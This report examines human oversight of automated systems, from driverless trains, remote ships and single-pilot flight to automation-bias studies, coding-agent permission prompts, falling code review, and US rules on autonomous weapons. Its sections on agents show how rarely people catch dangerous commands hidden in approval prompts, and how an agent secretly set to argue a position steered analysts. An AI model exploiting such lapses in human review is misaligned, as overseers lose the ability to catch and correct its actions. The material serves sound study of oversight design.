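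One accident does not show that unattended trains are more dangerous. Accident rates are also hard to compare, because unattended lines are often newer and more likely to have platform doors, which would prevent falls on a line with drivers too.

The number of staff a driverless line needs depends on how quickly its operator wants to reach a stranded train. Suppose a line runs 30 trains for 18 hours a day, seven days a week. Putting a driver in every cab takes 3,780 working hours a week, while having ten roaming staff on duty at a time takes 1,260. Some metro operators give up much of that saving by keeping an attendant on every train.

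### A ship's bridge on land

A remote control centre replaces some or all of a ship's bridge with desks on shore or aboard another ship. Operators see charts, radar, camera images, engine readings and alarms. An officer on board can also feel the ship roll, hear a change in the engine and look out of the window. A remote operator gets this information only if a sensor measures it and a screen or loudspeaker conveys it.

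Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, warn that remote operators may know too little about the ship's surroundings or receive more sensor data than they can use. Researchers have proposed reproducing engine-room sound ashore to help engineers diagnose faults. In tests, three-dimensional and virtual-reality displays made people better at detecting collisions.

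Network delay matters less for remotely operated ships than for remote driving, because ships are slow. But a heavy ship takes a long time to turn or stop, so the operator has to decide early.

A scale published by Maritime UK, an industry body, describes how decisions can pass between ship and shore. Under "directed" control, the ship may suggest a change of course but needs permission to make it. Under "delegated" control, it announces the change and makes it unless the operator objects in time. Under "monitored" control, it changes course and then reports it. A ship may use several of these arrangements on one voyage, so the operator has to know which one applies at any moment.

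### What drone crashes suggest about ships

Few remotely operated ships exist, so Lynch and her colleagues studied the crash of a British military drone to identify problems such ships are likely to have. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper was landing in a crosswind at West Wales Airport during a training exercise. Its automatic landing system did not detect contact with the ground, so it aborted the landing and the drone began to climb for another attempt.

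The crew in the ground station thought the drone had landed. Air traffic control had reported a touchdown, and the drone's camera showed grass that appeared stationary. The camera was facing backwards, as usual during landing, to protect its lens. The crew missed an inconspicuous alert on another screen showing that the system had aborted the landing. Four seconds after the system aborted, the pilot ordered an abort too, then cut the engine two seconds later. The drone fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

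The automation was handling the problem until the pilot intervened. A pilot on board would probably have felt the aircraft climbing, but the crew on the ground had to notice a mode change on a display.

Five people were in the drone's small control station instead of the usual three. Someone behind the pilots said "engine cut", and the pilots could not tell who. They had not practised this situation because the simulator could not reproduce it. The simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the drone had 760 possible failures and alerts. Many of those alerts may be minor, so training may have covered more than 9% of the dangers. Lynch and colleagues recommend prominent alerts with sound, careful use of video, clear lines of command and more practice with unusual failures.

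The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with ships has limits. They relied mainly on one official accident report, they already knew the outcome, and a ship's crew would rarely have only six seconds. The lesson about video probably applies to ships better than the one about time pressure. In an earlier study of a control display for uncrewed vessels, the rear camera view could also distract operators.

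Handovers create another risk. Military drones often take off under the control of a crew near the runway, which then hands them over to a crew much farther away. The new crew has to know what the aircraft is doing, and the crew's controls have to match the aircraft's current settings.

In April 2006, a mismatch between the controls on two consoles destroyed a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection was flying near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the neighbouring one, normally used for the camera. A lever on that console was in a position that shut off the fuel once the console controlled the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had not followed the checklist, which called for matching the controls before switching. He did not realise that the engine had stopped, though a pilot in a cockpit could hardly have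 missed the silence.

This handover took place within a single control station, with no distance or change of shift to complicate it. A design that blocked the transfer of control until the levers matched would have protected against the mistake better than a checklist.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code is voluntary, took effect on 1 July and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). Governments can also apply it to smaller cargo ships.

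IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, even when software is steering. Its main provisions on people are:

- **Location.** The master may work from a remote centre if nobody is on board. If anyone is aboard, the master should be there too.
- **Transfer of command.** Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation before taking command.
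- **Intervention.** The master has to approve the voyage plan and any change to it. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.
- **Staffing.** A centre that operates several ships needs a separate staffing document for each and an approved plan for sharing watches and other tasks. Adding a ship may require a fresh look at the original approval.
- **Loss of control.** If a ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state, the maritime counterpart of a car's minimal risk condition.

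The code's provisions on transferring command handle handovers sensibly but set no minimum times. Under the code, remote operators should also "always" be able and prepared to take over, but Bainbridge's work and the vigilance experiments give reason to doubt that they can be. The code states that watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive but does not specify how.

The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* questions whether any function can be completely autonomous under such rules. This seems mainly a question of what "autonomous" means, since a ship can choose its own course for hours while a master remains responsible for it, much as a control room still supervises an unattended train.

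A ship without a crew also has nobody aboard to pull a survivor from the water. IMO members decided in 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress and would need a plan for doing so, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). A remote operator can find a lifeboat on camera and relay its position much more easily than lift an injured person aboard.

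Governments plan to gather experience with the code before they make it binding. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* sets targets of 2030 for adopting a mandatory code and 2032 for its entry into force, though several delegations thought 2036 more realistic. The committee postponed a proposal on how people and automation should interact until this trial period. It expects to discuss the framework for the trial in December 2026. The delay is reasonable if operators report near misses and failed handovers as well as successful voyages.

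### One pilot awake in cruise

Airlines put a third or fourth pilot on many long flights so that two can always be at the controls while others rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum crew operations, in which two pilots would share the controls for take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Single-pilot operations would use one pilot for the whole flight.

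The manufacturers argue that the autopilot already does most of the flying in cruise, and that new equipment could reduce workload and detect an incapacitated pilot. European rules offer a precedent by letting one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, but the proposals would leave one pilot alone for periods of 120 to 150 minutes.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The research drew on a pilot survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. It gives a good picture of what the second pilot does:

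| Second pilot's duty | Possible replacement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Sensors, or regular visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of impairment; some cargo flights have no cabin crew |
| Check decisions | Aircraft systems, or the pilot's own second look | Current systems cannot check every decision |
| Share the work in an emergency | Wake the sleeping pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
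| Share radio calls | Text messages with controllers | The pilot flying still has to deal with them alone |

In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 1.5 minutes to notice when a colleague simulated subtle incapacitation. If cabin crew checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for 7.5 minutes on average, and they might still miss subtle confusion.

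The lone pilot may also become drowsy. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Workload stayed comfortable, but the pilots were bored.

A sleeping colleague is a poor backup in a fast-developing emergency. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeper would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

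The simulator results were mixed. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operations. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. In the A350 experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Crews also found it hard to start working as a team again. A specific briefing procedure might have helped, but the A320 experiment did not provide one, and it had few participants.

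The research concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well several planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details, so the finding does not prove that the idea is unsafe. Still, it is reasonable to expect the companies proposing to remove a safeguard to supply evidence for its replacement.

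EASA also found insufficient evidence that one pilot could match two with today's cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Flying the whole trip alone is the harder case because there is no second pilot on board to wake. If the pilot collapsed, the aircraft would have to land itself or someone on the ground would have to land it.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. Their international federation said science now supported its concerns and that safety should not give way to commercial convenience (Aviationline, *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). Pilots also have jobs to protect, but some aviation doctors and scientists share their safety objection. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-pilot cockpit as a main protection against risk.

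EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before reconsidering the rules, the agency wants cockpits that can help manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and recognise security threats. AFM expected Airbus to continue its research during the pause (*European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, 2025).

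### Why metros came first

A metro operator controls most of what its trains can encounter because it owns the track, keeps other traffic off it and knows where every train should be. A train cannot swerve, so the software mainly has to control its speed and stop it in the right place. Stopping is usually safe, and staff can often reach a stranded train within minutes.

Operators also paid to make these surroundings simpler. They installed platform doors to keep people off the track, so trains did not need to recognise a child there. Operators cannot control the ocean or the weather in this way. A ship shares the water with fishing boats and yachts, it may drift if it stops, and help can be days away. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its automation must either keep flying until a capable person takes over or land the aircraft itself.

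Military drones have flown in open skies without crews on board for decades, but armed forces can accept losing a drone more readily than an airline can accept losing a plane full of passengers. A drone can still endanger people on the ground. Similarly, losing a cargo ship with no one on board is easier to accept than losing a ferry, although the cargo ship could still collide with a ship full of people.

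## Approving what a machine proposes

Many operators now check a machine's decisions, much as the second pilot in an airliner checks the first pilot's. The machine proposes a diagnosis, a route or a computer command, and the operator approves or rejects it. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Approval prevents errors only if the operator notices that a proposal is wrong.

### What an approver needs

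Suppose software misreads 5 of every 100 scans, and a doctor has to approve each reading. If the doctor catches four of the five errors, one gets through. If the doctor catches only one error in ten, an average of 4.5 get through, so the approval step takes up the doctor's time and adds very little safety.

A doctor who examines the scan has evidence that does not come from the software. If the doctor reads only the software's summary, they can tell whether it makes sense, but not whether it fits this patient. Programmers have the same problem when a prompt shows them a command but not the files it will delete.

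An approver needs time to look at the evidence, the competence to judge it, and a real option to refuse. Some products do not provide that option. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could neither approve nor deny what the agent did there. Even when approvers can refuse, doing so may count against them, for instance if an employer judges them by how many cases they clear in an hour.

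Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display indicates a fire. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. An approval step mainly guards against errors of commission, because the operator has no proposal to reject when the machine misses a problem.

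### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they had to keep a target centred and respond to events shown on gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The gauges were always correct.

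When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time, although they had no information that the first group lacked. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Radiologists have more training to rely on than students in a simulator. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

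| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, so its percentages are imprecise. The scale also makes the errors look somewhat worse than they are, since two neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment. Still, the wrong suggestions swayed radiologists who had the X-ray in front of them, the skill to read it and the right to disagree.

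Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft from pictures. After giving a first answer, some received advice and were told it came from either a human analyst or an AI system. Participants could then change their answers.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance on the AI also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was supposed to be. The participants were members of the public answering an online survey with nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of how attitudes to AI vary than of how officers behave when they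 approve a strike.

A more recent experiment shows how a machine's reasoning can replace a person's own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 50 analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of its coding agent, Claude Code. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers randomly assigned the agent one option to argue for and did not tell the analysts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence.

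Later, 77% of the analysts justified a choice with arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation mainly reflected their own judgement. Following the agent was not a mistake, because both options were defensible, but an approver who has adopted the machine's argument as their own no longer has an independent view to check it against.

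The agent had less influence on whether analysts recommended expanding the programme, which depended more on the numerical results. In the main model, its effect on the overall recommendation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069), according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. That is mildly reassuring, since the analysts had a fixed threshold to compare the results against.

### Which remedies work

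In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation gives an approver something to check, but it comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it is not independent evidence. A fluent explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People who faced these obstacles were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who were only given explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which gives a company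 that sells software to its users a reason not to adopt them.

People who decide before hearing a machine's recommendation can still be swayed by it. Some of Anthropic's analysts had stated a preference before the agent presented its argument. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a second experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable in *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits* (1998), it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more often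 and made fewer errors. It may be hard to make people feel more responsible when their profession already demands it. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence for their decisions that had not been there, which suggests that asking approvers to explain their decisions afterwards is a poor way to find out what they checked.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered difficult questions with deliberately wrong AI hints and could always say that they did not know. With the hints, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without them, while confidence nearly doubled. Financial rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, TecnoAndroid reports.

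A second person may not help either. In *Automation bias and errors: Are crews better than individuals?* (2000), Skitka's team found that pairs missed events the automation didn't announce (errors of omission) and followed its wrong directives (errors of commission) as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This makes sense, because people who know that advice can be wrong can check each piece of it, but to catch events the system doesn't report, they have to watch everything constantly.

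### Permission prompts

Software agents have made approval a routine task for programmers. A programmer describes a change, and the agent reads the existing code, writes new code and runs commands to test it. Many of these commands are harmless, but one might delete files or send private data to a public website. Agents therefore often ask the programmer for permission before running a command.

Experienced users skip this step more often than new users. Anthropic's figures from early 2026, based on its own usage records, show that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared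 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures compare different people, and those who enjoy delegating may be more likely to stay for 750 sessions. Not every interruption means that the user caught an error, either. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

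*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, is an independent check on Anthropic's data. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They pushed back on its response after about 46% of prompts, even when they left all the code writing to the agent, so they were clearly paying some attention to the results. But code written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, so users who push back on what looks wrong evidently still miss many problems.

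Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many people approve them without reading. The approval rate alone does not show this, because a careful user would also approve nearly all the prompts if nearly all the commands were safe.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made them worse, but they missed most of the commands even early on.

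An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The two sets of results can be combined:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier's clearance and the tester's approval for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed.

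Anthropic reported these figures itself and has a commercial interest in the result. It also says that customers who use automatic approval produce about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. The comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which a good approver has to let through. Even so, manual approval would look like a strong safeguard only if the true catch rate were far higher than the reported 13.6%.

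On 14 August, Anthropic began making this classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual commands. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different. But plans come up less often than commands, and the user knows best what the task is for. Asking people to approve a few plans and leaving the hundreds of commands to a classifier probably uses their attention better than asking them to approve everything.

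### Reviewing twice as much code

Companies usually have a second check before new code goes into use. A developer submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. If agents help each developer write more code, the reviewers have more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Its chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI, and by April 2026 AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests.

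| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but only part of that increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.46 times.

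The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers handled most of the extra pull requests by approving them without comment. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

In absolute terms, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the baseline period, about 39 received a written human comment and 11 received no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the baseline period, of which about 65 received a written human comment and 99 received no human review.

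So far, the company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed roughly level, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues rightly treat these as coarse measures. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and nobody undoes a change until they discover what is wrong with it. Much of the old review may also have added little safety, or AI reviewers may now catch what people used to catch.

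Evidence from other projects suggests that the decline in review is concentrated among certain people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, which implies that a few very prolific contributors account for it. Among the study's "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

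Review comments per thousand lines also fell for code written without AI. If this is because reviewers have less attention to give, a rule that applies only to AI-written code would miss part of the problem.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found much less review in the open-source projects it examined, where 79% of merged pull requests written with AI received no outside review or comment. The two studies sampled different projects and counted review differently, so neither number describes programming as a whole. *On Autopilot?* also found that AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in a project were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Changes from newcomers need more scrutiny, because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

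### Long tasks

As agents take on longer tasks, people review the individual steps less and the result more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how this works among its own researchers. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure is self-reported and relies on an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded. It also leaves out failed tasks, some of which a timely intervention might have saved. OpenAI doesn't separate corrections of serious mistakes from minor steering, so the figure doesn't show how much people contributed.

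Stepping in halfway through such a task is like a driver taking over from an automated car. The person has to work out what the agent has done over several hours, often while other agents are running. A researcher may have all afternoon for this, rather than the seconds a driver has, but also has far more to read.

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff describes the same pressure on attention. According to Inc. Russia, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply, and the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. The waiting itself may not matter much, because an idle agent costs much less than a circling drone, but there is a danger that people will shorten the queue by approving work they have not read.

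### The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code

The US Department of Defense requires human approval for some code. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction requiring this on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

The Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026) requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. All AI-generated code counts as "unverified input" and must go through the same or similar review and testing as human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for it and must record which AI models they used. Relevant team members must be trained in common weaknesses of AI-generated code.

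It is sensible to require approval only for critical functions, because this saves reviewers' attention for the changes that could do the most harm. Requiring tests as well gives reviewers evidence that does not depend on the agent's description of its own work. Accountability is a weaker protection, since it made little difference to the pilots.

Some military reviewers seem willing to reject what AI proposes. A software official at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren division estimated that teams there reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. That figure may include rough drafts that programmers discard as they work.

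The instruction's section on AI does not limit how many changes one person may approve in a day or require reviewers to record what they checked. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. Such an approval could satisfy the Pentagon's requirement for human review even if the reviewer had not read the code.

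## Who selects and approves targets for weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense has no general rule that a person must approve every target, although it does require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software. Its main directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons mostly by who selects the target.

### Who does what in an attack

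Suppose an army brigade wants to destroy a group of enemy tanks with armed drones. People or machines have to find the tanks, identify them as hostile, track them, select them as targets, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If its design lets an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the directive calls it operator-supervised. The directive does not use the seven steps, so the table applies the directive's definitions to them.

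| Step | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Weapon or person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Identify | Weapon or person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Track | Weapon or person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Select | Operator | Weapon | Weapon |
| Approve | Operator | Nobody, but the operator can stop the attack | Nobody |
| Engage | Weapon, which may also time the shot | Weapon | Weapon |
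| Assess | Usually people | Operator, while deciding whether to step in | People, if any pictures reach them |

Even with an unsupervised weapon, a commander decides whether to activate it, where, and for how long.

The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests, because it includes homing missiles that nobody can call back after launch. The operator is in the loop when choosing the target but may be unable to reverse that decision a second later.

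Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or request operator input if it cannot. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, provided these weapons select equipment rather than people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban any class of weapon.

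### Judgment or control

The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A gun that protects a ship from missiles on the open sea may need little human judgment beyond an officer's decision about when to switch it on, whereas a drone that finds and attacks vehicles in a town needs much more.

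Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 began promoting in 2013. They generally mean that a person should understand the weapon, know the situation around the target, and be able to limit or stop the attack. This phrase has no agreed definition either.

A person can exercise judgment about an attack without keeping control of it, as when an officer studies a target for an hour and then launches a missile that cannot be recalled. An operator who has three seconds to press a stop button has some control but hardly any time for judgment. The practical disagreement is about autonomous weapons, which can be acceptable under the American standard if people used enough judgment when they designed, tested and activated them. Many supporters of human control want a person to know what the weapon is about to hit.

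The directive is more specific about the controls, which must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, show the weapon's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Testers can check these requirements much more easily than they can measure judgment.

### The formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case that is hard to fit into the semi-autonomous class. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so the operator has made a valid selection. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

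A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the formation broke up just after the reconnaissance aircraft saw it, its tanks could be anywhere in an area of

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

If it broke up five minutes before the drones arrived, the area would be about 20 square kilometres.

The size of the area affects how many mistakes the drones make. Suppose it contains ten tanks from the formation and 40 other vehicles, and that the software recognises 95% of tanks but also mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. On average, the drones will lock on to 9.5 tanks and two other vehicles, so 17% of their targets will be wrong. If a larger area contains the same ten tanks and 400 other vehicles, drones with the same software will lock on to 20 of the other vehicles, and 68% of their targets will be wrong.

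The directive states that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. Even if a drone recognized tanks perfectly, one that attacked any tank of the right model could hit a tank that was never in the formation or one whose crew was trying to surrender.

The best reading is that the swarm stops being semi-autonomous when it starts to search by type. The case is harder if a surveillance aircraft has followed each tank since the operator chose the formation, because the drones can then still attack the vehicles that the operator selected. Otherwise, the drones have to send the operator new pictures for approval or abandon the attack. If the commander expects jamming to block these requests, the question has to be settled before launch. Limiting the search to a few square kilometres and ten minutes would reduce mistakes, but the operator still would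 not have selected the targets.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three airmen aboard the two planes.

The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's electronic identification was apparently not working, and the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the traffic overhead. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

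In the second case, probably no one decided to fire. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander responded to an apparent ballistic missile by ordering the battery's launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, which it had engaged nine times. But the board found that Patriot operated largely automatically, that operators had learned to trust its software, that electronic identification of friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that units shared too little information about what was in the air. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

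Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period the board examined, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft. That is one loss for every 20,500 sorties, but it is also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare error accounted for a large share of the engagements.

The board's recommendation to give the operator a larger role is reasonable, but it helps only if the operator has information the machine lacks. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already choose whether to fire, and better information about friendly aircraft would probably have helped them more than another approval step. Patriot crews also face the monitoring problem Bainbridge described, since they may watch friendly aircraft for weeks before a missile arrives.

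### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator before the drone reaches its target. Both sides therefore use software to finish the attack. The operator finds a target on the video feed and selects it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy.

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests by Ukraine's defence ministry in September 2026. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at the start, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a bus drives up beside the target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone is still semi-autonomous,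 because a person selected the vehicle.

The military advantage is large if the manufacturers are right. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module, claims that the module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to a drone's cost. Even with the smallest improvement and the highest added cost, the cost per hit would fall by 40% (1.2 / 2 = 0.6). The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, which could reflect wider use as well as better aim.

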